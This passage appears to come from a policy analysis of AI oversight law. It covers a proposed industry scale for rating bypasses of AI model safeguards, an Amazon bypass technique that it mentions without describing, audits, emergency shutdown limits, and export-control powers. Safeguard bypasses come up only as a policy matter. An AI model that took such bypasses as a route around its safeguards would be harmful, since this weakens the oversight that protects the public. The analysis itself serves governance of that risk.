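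Since then, Anthropic has been drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The ratings would depend on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same work. An audit statute could have a public body set such a scale, so that developers do not write the standard for their own recalls.

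An auditor could also have checked in advance how Anthropic would respond to an emergency. A practice run might have revealed that the company could not cut off foreign users without cutting off everyone, a limitation that turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. An independent record of the earlier tests would have given officials more to rely on than competing claims from Amazon and Anthropic.

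A yearly audit could not have caught a technique that officials learned about within three days of the release. The government would still need an emergency power, and the provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act would at least come with deadlines and a hearing. A statute would not stop officials from making informal requests, but it could require them to put each request in writing and publish it after a fixed delay. Without that requirement, developers who volunteer for outside audits under the September accord might do so only because officials informally asked them to, as OpenAI did when it limited its release.

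An audit statute would also leave the export power in place unless Congress limited it. The Atlantic Council wants legislation because a later president could undo any reform made by executive order. Conner wants disclosure and access to the courts whichever law the government uses to restrict a model. Covering every such law is essential, because otherwise a Secretary of Commerce who found the new procedures inconvenient could send another letter under export control law.
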